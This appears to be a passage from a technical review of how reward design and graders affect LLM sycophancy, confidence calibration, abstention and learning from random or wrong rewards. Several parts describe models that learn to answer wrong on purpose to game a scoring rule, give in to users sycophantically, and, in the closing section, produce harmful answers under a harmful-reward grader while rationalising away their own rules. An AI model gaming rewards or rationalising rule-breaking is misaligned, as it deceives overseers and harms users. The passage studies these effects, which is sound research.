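This doesn't rule out that preference-based graders increase sycophancy in other settings. The three families learned from stored preferences through DPO or a similar method. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can have a stronger effect, as it did in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments. Other models also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues note that this data may have passed on some sycophancy from those models' own preference training.

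The starting model's contribution depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Models that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. However, when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, these models mostly kept it, while every later checkpoint gave in more often. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage through to the released model.

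Yao and colleagues also explain that counting changed answers can mislead, because training can make a model switch less often without reducing the effect of the user's suggestion. They measure how strongly a model favors its answer by the log-odds of that answer over the one the user suggests. The suggestion reduces this lead by an amount they call the push, and the model switches to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the correct answer is three times as likely as the user's, the lead is log 3 ≈ 1.1, and a push of 1.5 is enough to change the model's answer. If later training makes the correct answer 20 times as likely, the lead rises to 3.0 and the same push is no longer enough.

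Training after the text-prediction stage multiplied these leads by about two to twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. Firmer models therefore changed their answers less often in response to a claim in the prompt, but their wrong answers were also harder to correct. In Tülu 3, the leads grew during supervised fine-tuning and DPO but not during the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, so rewarding correctness doesn't always make a model firmer.

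The fall from 23% to 4% in the truth serum experiment could likewise be due to larger leads, a smaller push from the user's statement, or both. Measuring the log-odds of each answer with and without the statement, before and after training, would distinguish these explanations, but Mytsyk and colleagues counted only changed answers.

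## Stated confidence under different scoring rules

Even a perfect checker can train an overconfident model, because the result also depends on how the scoring rule turns verdicts into points. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a blind guess earns more on average than "I don't know", and claiming certainty carries no penalty. In one experiment, a scoring rule that also rewarded stated confidence for matching accuracy cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy, though a later study found losses on the hardest problems. The checker also matters. A rigid one led a model to abstain on nearly every question, and preference reward models scored more confident answers higher, whether or not they were right.

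### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then p for answering and 0 for abstaining, so guessing is better than abstaining even if p is 1%. If the model also states its confidence, the reward doesn't depend on that number and so creates no incentive to make it accurate. Training may even raise it if the model tends to state higher confidence when it is right, because reinforcing right answers also reinforces the confidence stated with them.

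If a right answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if p is above 50%. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this rule, in which a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t) and answering beats abstaining only if p is above t. A developer who wants answers only when the model is at least 90% likely to be right would set the penalty at 9.

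### A reward for honest confidence

Abstaining is all or nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward for correctness:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is known as the Brier score. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

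E[R] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term vanishes only when q = p, so honest confidence earns the most for any given answer. An honest model then earns p², which grows with p, so it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For a question that the model has a 40% chance of getting right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
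|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.20 |

The reward needs both the correctness term and the squared-error penalty. With the penalty alone, a model that honestly states its probability p of being correct would earn −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.24 in this example, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The penalty's weight also matters. If it is doubled, honest answers earn p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model would again earn more by deliberately answering those questions wrong.

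Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules can replace the squared error if honest confidence gets the best average score and the penalties are bounded. The logarithmic score doesn't qualify because its penalty is unbounded, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh it.

### Adding calibration to a correctness reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with either the plain correctness reward or the RLCR reward. One pair of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The other pair used 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested each model on similar questions and on several other datasets:

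| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with HotpotQA runs) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (compared with mathematics runs) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
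| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On similar questions, the correctness reward lowered calibration error by raising accuracy while the model's stated confidence stayed high. On HotpotQA, the trained model answered 63% of questions correctly. Its calibration error and the average squared error of its confidence were both 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, as we would expect if it claimed to be certain every time. The untrained model was already about 93% confident on average, so most of the overconfidence existed before training. On other datasets, accuracy hardly rose and calibration got worse.

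The two runs in each pair also differed in their prompts. The RLCR prompt asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The other model trained without stating any confidence, and the researchers asked it for a number only during testing. To measure how much the analysis contributed, they tested both HotpotQA models with and without it. These are the calibration errors on HotpotQA, with those for the other datasets in brackets:

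| Training reward | No analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.37 (0.46) | 0.34 (0.39) |
| RLCR | 0.09 (0.26) | 0.03 (0.21) |

The reward accounts for a difference of about 0.3 on HotpotQA and 0.2 elsewhere, while the analysis accounts for 0.03 to 0.07. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, since only the RLCR model was trained to state a confidence.

A developer could also keep the policy's reward unchanged and train a second model to predict when the policy is right. On HotpotQA, such a classifier had a calibration error of 0.07, and on mathematics it had the same error as RLCR, 0.10. In both cases it did worse than RLCR on other datasets, and this approach requires running two large models.

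### A range of scoring rules

Tan and colleagues compared many more rules, and their models stated a confidence with every answer, even when only correctness earned reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B on some of them. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on its own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, on the hardest problems in BigMath, and on the easiest in DeepMath-103K, another mathematics set:

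| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
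| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the squared error alone, the model learned to answer incorrectly, as the formula predicts. With the doubled squared error, it lost 16% of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and 54% on hard ones, so it seems to have stopped attempting some questions, mostly hard ones. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

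On DeepMath, the model stopped giving right answers under the doubled penalty, even on easy problems where it could have been right about half the time. Low stated confidence may be the reason. Under this rule, a right answer earns 4q − 1 more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence q, so if training first lowers an overconfident model's confidence below 25%, right answers start to earn less than wrong ones. Yet the model kept trying on the hard BigMath problems, where giving up should also have increased its reward, so the formula can't predict whether a particular run will lead the model to give up.

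Tan and colleagues also designed rules that encourage honesty but penalise errors in one direction more heavily. One of these, the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. At p = 40%, stating 60% under this rule lowers the average reward by 0.043 compared with honesty, while stating 20% lowers it by 0.027. With the ordinary squared error, either misstatement lowers it by 0.04.

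The trained models mostly followed the predicted order. Those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and confidence fell relative to accuracy as the rules penalised overconfidence more. On BigMath, both the ordinary squared error and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models. Qwen3-4B on DeepMath was an exception, which the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers. The hybrid also reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%, although the researchers describe accuracies as "largely similar".

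### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The squared-error reward acts on stated confidence, and training can change either stated confidence or the confidence calculated from token probabilities without changing the other. After a long solution, the probability of the final answer is a poor measure of confidence because the preceding text has usually determined the answer. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model trained with a correctness reward, this probability had a calibration error of 0.36, although it ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well.

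Stated confidence also depends on how the experimenter asks for it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. Tuning worsened the calibration of the answer probabilities, and usually of stated confidence too. The tuned models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer, depending on the method, when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's. These models differ in much more than their grader, but the results show why comparisons have to use the same measure and prompt throughout.

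In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and a correctness reward. During training, the model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This confidence appears to be measured from token probabilities, because the overconfidence scores reported with it match the study's results for that measure. A correctness reward should raise token probabilities, since training without a KL penalty can concentrate all the probability on one solution.

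Accuracy on these problems also rose, from 27.5% to 42.5%, so the rise in confidence doesn't by itself show that overconfidence grew. Ma and colleagues argue that it did, because their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. That measure is supposed to be the part of the calibration error that comes from groups of answers with too much confidence. By the paper's formula, it can't exceed the total calibration error, yet the total reported for the trained model is only 0.248, so the published figures must have been calculated some other way. For stated confidence, calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. As in Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model was still badly overconfident after training, but less so on the kind of problem it was trained on.

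### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and concluded that it gains calibration at the expense of accuracy, whereas Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss. The individual benchmarks show where the two studies part ways:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, correctness reward | Calibration error | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
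| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 0.105 | 90.2% | 0.051 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 0.277 | 75.0% | 0.143 |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 0.370 | 60.5% | 0.132 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 0.515 | 32.8% | 0.224 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 0.593 | 24.1% | 0.134 |
| Average | 57.4% | 0.372 | 56.5% | 0.139 |

RLCR was more accurate than the GRPO model on the three easier benchmarks and less accurate on the two hardest. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 7-point drop on AIME 2024 is about two problems. On average, RLCR scored 0.9 points lower than the GRPO model when both had to state a confidence, and 3.9 points lower than the 60.4% the GRPO model scored when it didn't have to. The untrained model also scored lower when it had to state a confidence (46.4% instead of 49.0%), so the request itself probably explains part of the 3.9-point gap.

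RLCR might lower accuracy on hard problems because it rewards improvement less where the model usually fails. A model that states its true chance of success, p, earns p² on average, so raising p from 20% to 30% adds 0.05 to its average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The plain correctness reward would add 0.10 in both cases. Ma and colleagues' programming results fit this pattern. RLCR lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench, a hard benchmark, but only from 94.4% to 93.1% on the easier HumanEval+. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the squared-error rule lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by about one point on hard BigMath problems and two on DeepMath, so any such effect was small there.

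Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation. Training can reduce an overconfident model's average confidence by making its most confident answers less likely. If those answers are also right more often than the rest, accuracy falls. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible answer and confidence, not how training moves towards them. The conflict between lowering confidence and preserving accuracy disappears if a model can lower its stated confidence without changing its answer.

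Their own method tries to do this by separating the rewards for the two parts of a response, so that only correctness determines the updates to the solution and only the accuracy of the stated confidence determines the updates to that number. The model averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. Without this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258.

The reward for confidence in this method is the negative distance from a target that combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers in its group. Because the distance is not squared, if the target were only whether the answer was right, a model with a 40% chance of being right would get a higher average reward by understating its confidence. Its average error would be 0.48 if it stated 40% and 0.40 if it stated 0%. Using only the group's share as the target gave 60.5% accuracy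 but a calibration error of 0.209, since right and wrong answers to the same question then had the same target.

Together, these studies suggest that calibration can improve greatly with little loss of accuracy, but that the size of the loss depends on the design of the scoring rule and the difficulty of the problems. None of them trains on easy and hard versions of the same kind of problem, so the effect of difficulty can't be separated from the effect of the dataset.

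### Changing who checks the answer

The calculations so far assume a perfect checker. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, prompting them to answer "I don't know" when unsure. In the main experiments, an LLM verifier compared each answer with the reference answer. Llama-3.1-8B could also consult web pages.

When a right answer earned +1 and everything else, including abstaining, earned −1, the model answered 60.3% of questions correctly and 39.5% wrongly, so it almost never abstained. When abstaining earned 0 instead, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on 24.0%. The change cut wrong answers by 20.1 percentage points and right answers by 3.7. If the model's other answers stayed the same, only about 16% of the answers it replaced with abstentions would have been right, well below the 50% above which guessing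 has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is a, answering pays only when 2p − 1 is above a, so the break-even chance is (1 + a)/2:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

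Wei and colleagues then kept the +1, 0 and −1 rule but replaced the LLM verifier with a simple rule-based one. The share of wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the truthfulness score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, also fell, from 37.2 with the LLM verifier to −3.6. The model therefore got essentially nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions.

False rejections can explain this collapse. If a checker accepts only a share s of right answers and no wrong ones, the average reward for answering is 2ps − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 1/(2s). At 86%, the average share that Huang and colleagues found for rule-based verifiers in mathematics, this threshold rises from 50% to 58%. At 47%, their figure for general science questions, the threshold is above 100%, so abstaining is better even when the model is certain to be right.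 Under a reward of 1 or 0, the same checker would slow learning but would never make the average reward for abstaining higher than for answering.

A lenient checker has the opposite effect. With the LLM verifier from Gupta and Joshi's review that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, guessing under the +1, 0 and −1 rule would have a positive expected reward whenever the answer had at least a 33% chance of being right. RLCR's scoring rule rewards honest confidence, but with a checker this lenient it would still train overconfidence, because it teaches the model to predict the checker's verdict. On a question with a 40% chance of a right answer, this verifier would accept 54% of answers, so the model would maximize its expected reward by stating 54% confidence.

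Generous errors may be most common on hard problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge built by their company, FuturixAI, that estimates the probability that an answer is right without seeing the reference answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same mathematics problems with either this judge or the answer key. Its MATH-500 score rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and 76.9% with the answer key. But when they trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, while 17% were right. They measured the judge's calibration but not the trained model's confidence.

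### Preference reward models and claims of confidence

Many preference reward models seem to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a test set for reward models. They made two copies of each answer and added a high confidence rating (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a low rating (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was a preferred or a rejected one. The models also chose the rejected answer much more often when it had the high rating and the preferred answer had the low one.

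To correct this, the researchers fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3-8B with PPO against either the original reward model or the corrected one. The prompts were the same, and a quarter of the single-turn ones asked for a confidence. These results are for tests in which the model answered without reasoning first:

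| Test | Accuracy, original reward model | Calibration error | Accuracy, corrected reward model | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 10.5% | 0.895 | 11.9% | 0.839 |
| Science (SciQ) | 90.4% | 0.096 | 89.8% | 0.027 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.5% | 0.222 | 77.1% | 0.121 |

Only the grader changed in this comparison, and accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in each case. With the original reward model, accuracy and calibration error again add up to about 100%, so the policy stated near certainty almost every time. Damani and colleagues' model did the same under a correctness reward, which did not depend on stated confidence, whereas this reward model gave higher scores for high stated confidence.

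The prompts also affected calibration. When Leng and colleagues used the original reward model with prompts that never asked for a confidence, calibration error was lower on all three tests. On SciQ and CommonsenseQA it was also lower than before training, although their summary describes ordinary PPO as harming calibration. A bias towards confident claims has less chance to affect the policy if its training answers contain no such claims.

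Their correction uses people's preferences in place of correctness. If raters prefer a wrong answer, as people with little time often did in Wen and colleagues' study, the corrected reward model learns to reward confidence in it. A second method avoids retraining the reward model. It removes the stated confidence, scores the answer alone, and then adds

2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

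with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This lowered calibration error too, to 0.046 on CommonsenseQA, but the formula doesn't reward honesty in the way the squared error does. It is a straight line in the stated confidence, so the largest reward always lies at one end of the scale. A model that expects an answer to score slightly above average earns the most by claiming certainty.

### A preference reward and a verifier on the same questions

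Leng and colleagues compared one preference reward model with another, while Damani, Tan and Ma and their colleagues all relied on answer keys. Wei and colleagues come closest to crossing this divide, because their comparison on CRAG also includes a model trained with RLHF. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B without web pages:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
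| RLHF | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Verifier, abstaining earns −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Verifier, abstaining earns 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Training with the verifier produced both the most and the fewest wrong answers, depending on the scoring rule, and RLHF fell in between. So the scoring rule made more difference here than the choice between a verifier and human preferences. With web pages, RLHF left the abstention rate at about 8%, the same as before training, while training with the verifier that penalised abstaining again brought it close to zero.

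RLHF did not make the model a better judge of its own knowledge in general. Across four sets of questions without web pages, its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7% and its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 57.8%. Wei and colleagues don't describe the reward model they used, so the RLHF run may have differed from the verifier runs in more than the grader. They also measured how often the models abstained, not their stated confidence. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same questions with each kind of grader, ask for a confidence level in every prompt, and include a reward model with Leng and colleagues' correction.

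## Random and deliberately wrong graders

A grader that gives rewards at random can't favour any kind of answer, so it helps test whether a model changed because of what its grader rewarded. In one experiment, random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on an answer key. Researchers still disagree about why, but the gain shrinks or disappears with most other model families and on newer test problems. When a grader rewards wrong or harmful answers, the bad behaviour can spread to unrelated questions. Experiments with supervised fine-tuning suggest that it spreads most when the model still represents the answers as wrong.

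### Five graders for the same mathematics problems

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with GRPO and no KL penalty. They changed only the rule that decided whether an answer earned 1 or 0:

| Grader | Answers that earn 1 | Change in MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Correct ones | +29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those matching the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
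| Wrong label | Those matching a most common answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Chance | Half of them, picked at random | +21.4 |
| Format | Those with something in the answer box | +13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%. On the 2024 AIME problems, accuracy rose by about 10 points with each of the last three graders and by 15.3 points with the answer key. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, the answer key did clearly better than the other graders, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

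The wrong-label run used a harder subset of the other runs' prompts, because it needed problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong. Only the random grader's rewards carried no information. The wrong-label rewards carried some, because a wrong label may be close to the right answer and the policy gets no reward unless it finishes with an answer that the program can read.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with every grader except the random one. The two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat with the spurious rewards and gained substantially only from the answer key, while the Llama models mostly gained little or got worse. Someone who tested a new grader only on Qwen2.5-Math could therefore have reported a large gain almost regardless of what the grader rewarded. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards*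 recommends testing several model families and including a spurious reward as a control. When the baseline is training with the random grader instead of the untrained model, Qwen2.5-Math's gain from the answer key on MATH-500 falls from 29.1 points to 7.7.

### Habits the model already had

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing Python code and then making up the program's output, since it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of MATH-500 answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and eventually to 95.6% with random rewards.

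More code explains only part of the improvement. If code and plain-language answers had kept their starting accuracies, a code share of 95.6% would have given 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues found a similar share in their own breakdown. Averaged over the graders, problems on which the model switched from plain language to code contributed 58.3% of the improvement.

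They also changed the models' use of Python directly. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points. When answers containing Python could no longer earn reward, the format grader stopped helping. The wrong-label grader still worked just as well on MATH-500, so it must have strengthened other useful habits, perhaps including less repetition.

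The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate when it used code. Code appeared in 92.2% of its answers, and those were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for answers without code. Training with the wrong-label grader made code less common. The same grader moved another model towards code, and both models improved, so its rewards are evidently not pure noise.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

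### How random rewards can push in one direction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so random rewards raise and lower the probability of any answer equally on average. Their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues first suggested, and in their 2026 revision present as the explanation, that clipping prevents this. Clipping is the part of PPO and GRPO that limits the size of each update. For every token, the algorithm compares the new probability with the old one,

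ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

and then maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where A is the answer's normalised reward and the clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, a positive A can no longer raise the token's probability, but a negative A can still lower it. Below 0.8, a negative A can no longer lower it, but a positive A can still raise it. Outside this range, random rewards no longer cancel, and the remainder pushes the token back.

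If a token's old probability was 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, so only the upward push can act. For a token at 2%, the limits are 1.6% and 2.4%, and both pushes can act. Over many updates, this difference favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

Random rewards helped when given to 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 prompts in a batch has a rewarded answer among its 16, but GRPO's scaling gives that answer an advantage A of √15 ≈ 3.9.

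When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared training algorithms and found that, with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow the expected reward more closely than GRPO does. Under GRPO, accuracy rose with one random seed and fell with another. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

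Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update is about 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio compares sizes but not directions. With random rewards, the larger part is noise, which grows only with the square root of the number of samples, while a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. A correction one-seventeenth as large that always pushed in the same direction would equal the noise after about 17² ≈ 290 samples, and each batch in these runs had about 2,000. The runs themselves are therefore better evidence than the ratio against the clipping explanation.

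A grader with no information can also raise confidence measured from token probabilities. In Chen and colleagues' runs with clipping, random rewards steadily made the policy's outputs less varied, and Shao and colleagues found that clipping raised the average probability of the tokens the policy wrote. A run with random rewards would show how much of the rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues saw with a correctness reward came from the update rule.

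### Memorised test problems

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2.0%.

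Wu and colleagues then generated five- and ten-step arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which favour every wrong answer, quickly ruined performance. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical skill.

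However, the generated problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They are long calculations with decimal answers, which the model seldom gets exactly right, so the accurate grader gave partial credit for close answers. Habits that help with competition problems may not help with these calculations. Wu and colleagues also rely on clipping in their explanation, because memorised answers are made of high-probability tokens. Their account differs from Shao and colleagues' mainly in saying that clipping strengthens recall rather than the use of code.

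In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall inside the trained model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. As training with wrong labels went on, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and traced the recall to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons there raised or lowered performance on the contaminated tests.

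This is good evidence that the model recalls some answers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recall. Yan and colleagues treated every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked, which would include problems the model solved by switching to code. On LiveMathBench, they found that correct, wrong and random rewards all produced a small gain on the same problems, and they suggest that a better answer format caused it.

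Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with random rewards and no clipping. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, whose training data may also have included the test, gained less. They argue that a model benefits if it is already strong on the problems. But they report signs of contamination in the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1, so this comparison can't rule contamination out.

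Their theory doesn't explain the accuracy gains either. For a group of G answers of which n are right, they calculate that replacing an accurate grader with random rewards lowers the right answers' total reward, measured relative to the group mean, by an average of n(G − n)/G. An accurate grader would give them exactly that total, so random rewards give them zero on average for every n. The formula may still explain why training is steadier for strong models.

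Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Settling it would take runs that vary one of these at a time, with several seeds, on problems newer than the model.

### A reward for format alone

Shao and colleagues' format grader raised accuracy, but a similar grader can also destroy it. In a small exploratory experiment from 2026, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained with GRPO on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside tags. The accuracy figures take the last number in the response as the answer:

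| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both, weighted 30% and 70% | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format reward, most of the accuracy loss happened in the first 20 steps, when accuracy fell to 0.060 and format compliance reached 0.968. Once every answer has the tags, all answers get the same reward and the updates stop, so further training doesn't restore the lost accuracy.

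The opposite results are compatible because a format reward affects accuracy only through other behaviors that change along with the format. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code reasoning became more common along with the answer box. The tiny model had no comparable behavior that raised its accuracy. Each row comes from a single run, so the smaller differences in accuracy are not convincing, though the collapse is.

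The experiment also compared rules for extracting the answer for an accuracy reward. The rule of taking the last number agreed best with an LLM's reading of the responses (F1 of 0.938), but the policy trained with it solved only 16 of 50 test problems, while the untrained model solved 23. The ranking of the policies changed when the test used sampled answers instead of the single most likely one, so the test is too small to show which rule works best for training.

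### Graders that reward bad answers

The wrong-label grader rewards a particular wrong answer, the one that the starting model gave more often than any other. By contrast, a grader that gives higher reward to incorrect answers in general lets the policy earn reward by failing on purpose. OpenAI's *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) used such graders to train a reasoning model, which then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. This spread from narrow training to harmful behaviour elsewhere is called emergent misalignment. The paper also identified an internal feature, a "toxic persona", that predicts and controls the effect.

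Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether earlier training in good behaviour protects a model against a bad reward. They mostly kept the prompts and the reward fixed and changed the starting model, so most of their comparisons are not grader swaps. The starting models were gpt-oss-20b and versions of it that had first learned to follow a constitution, a set of written rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation.

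Each harmful request appeared in two forms, one plain and one worded as a mathematics problem. A judge rewarded full answers to the mathematics version and penalized answers to the plain version. On new requests worded as mathematics, gpt-oss-20b's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with a constitution reached 60% by then and about matched gpt-oss-20b after 120 steps. On plain requests, gpt-oss-20b's rate barely rose, so the policy had learned when harmful answers would earn reward.

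In one set of runs, a judge that checked answers against the constitution replaced the judge of helpfulness on some of the other prompts. This slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65% after 120 steps. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm learned about as slowly as the rest, so that rule did not slow the others down.

The constitution had a clearer effect on the reasoning. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, the reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". For gpt-oss-20b, the share was 34%. A policy can thus learn to follow the reward while still referring to the rule it breaks.

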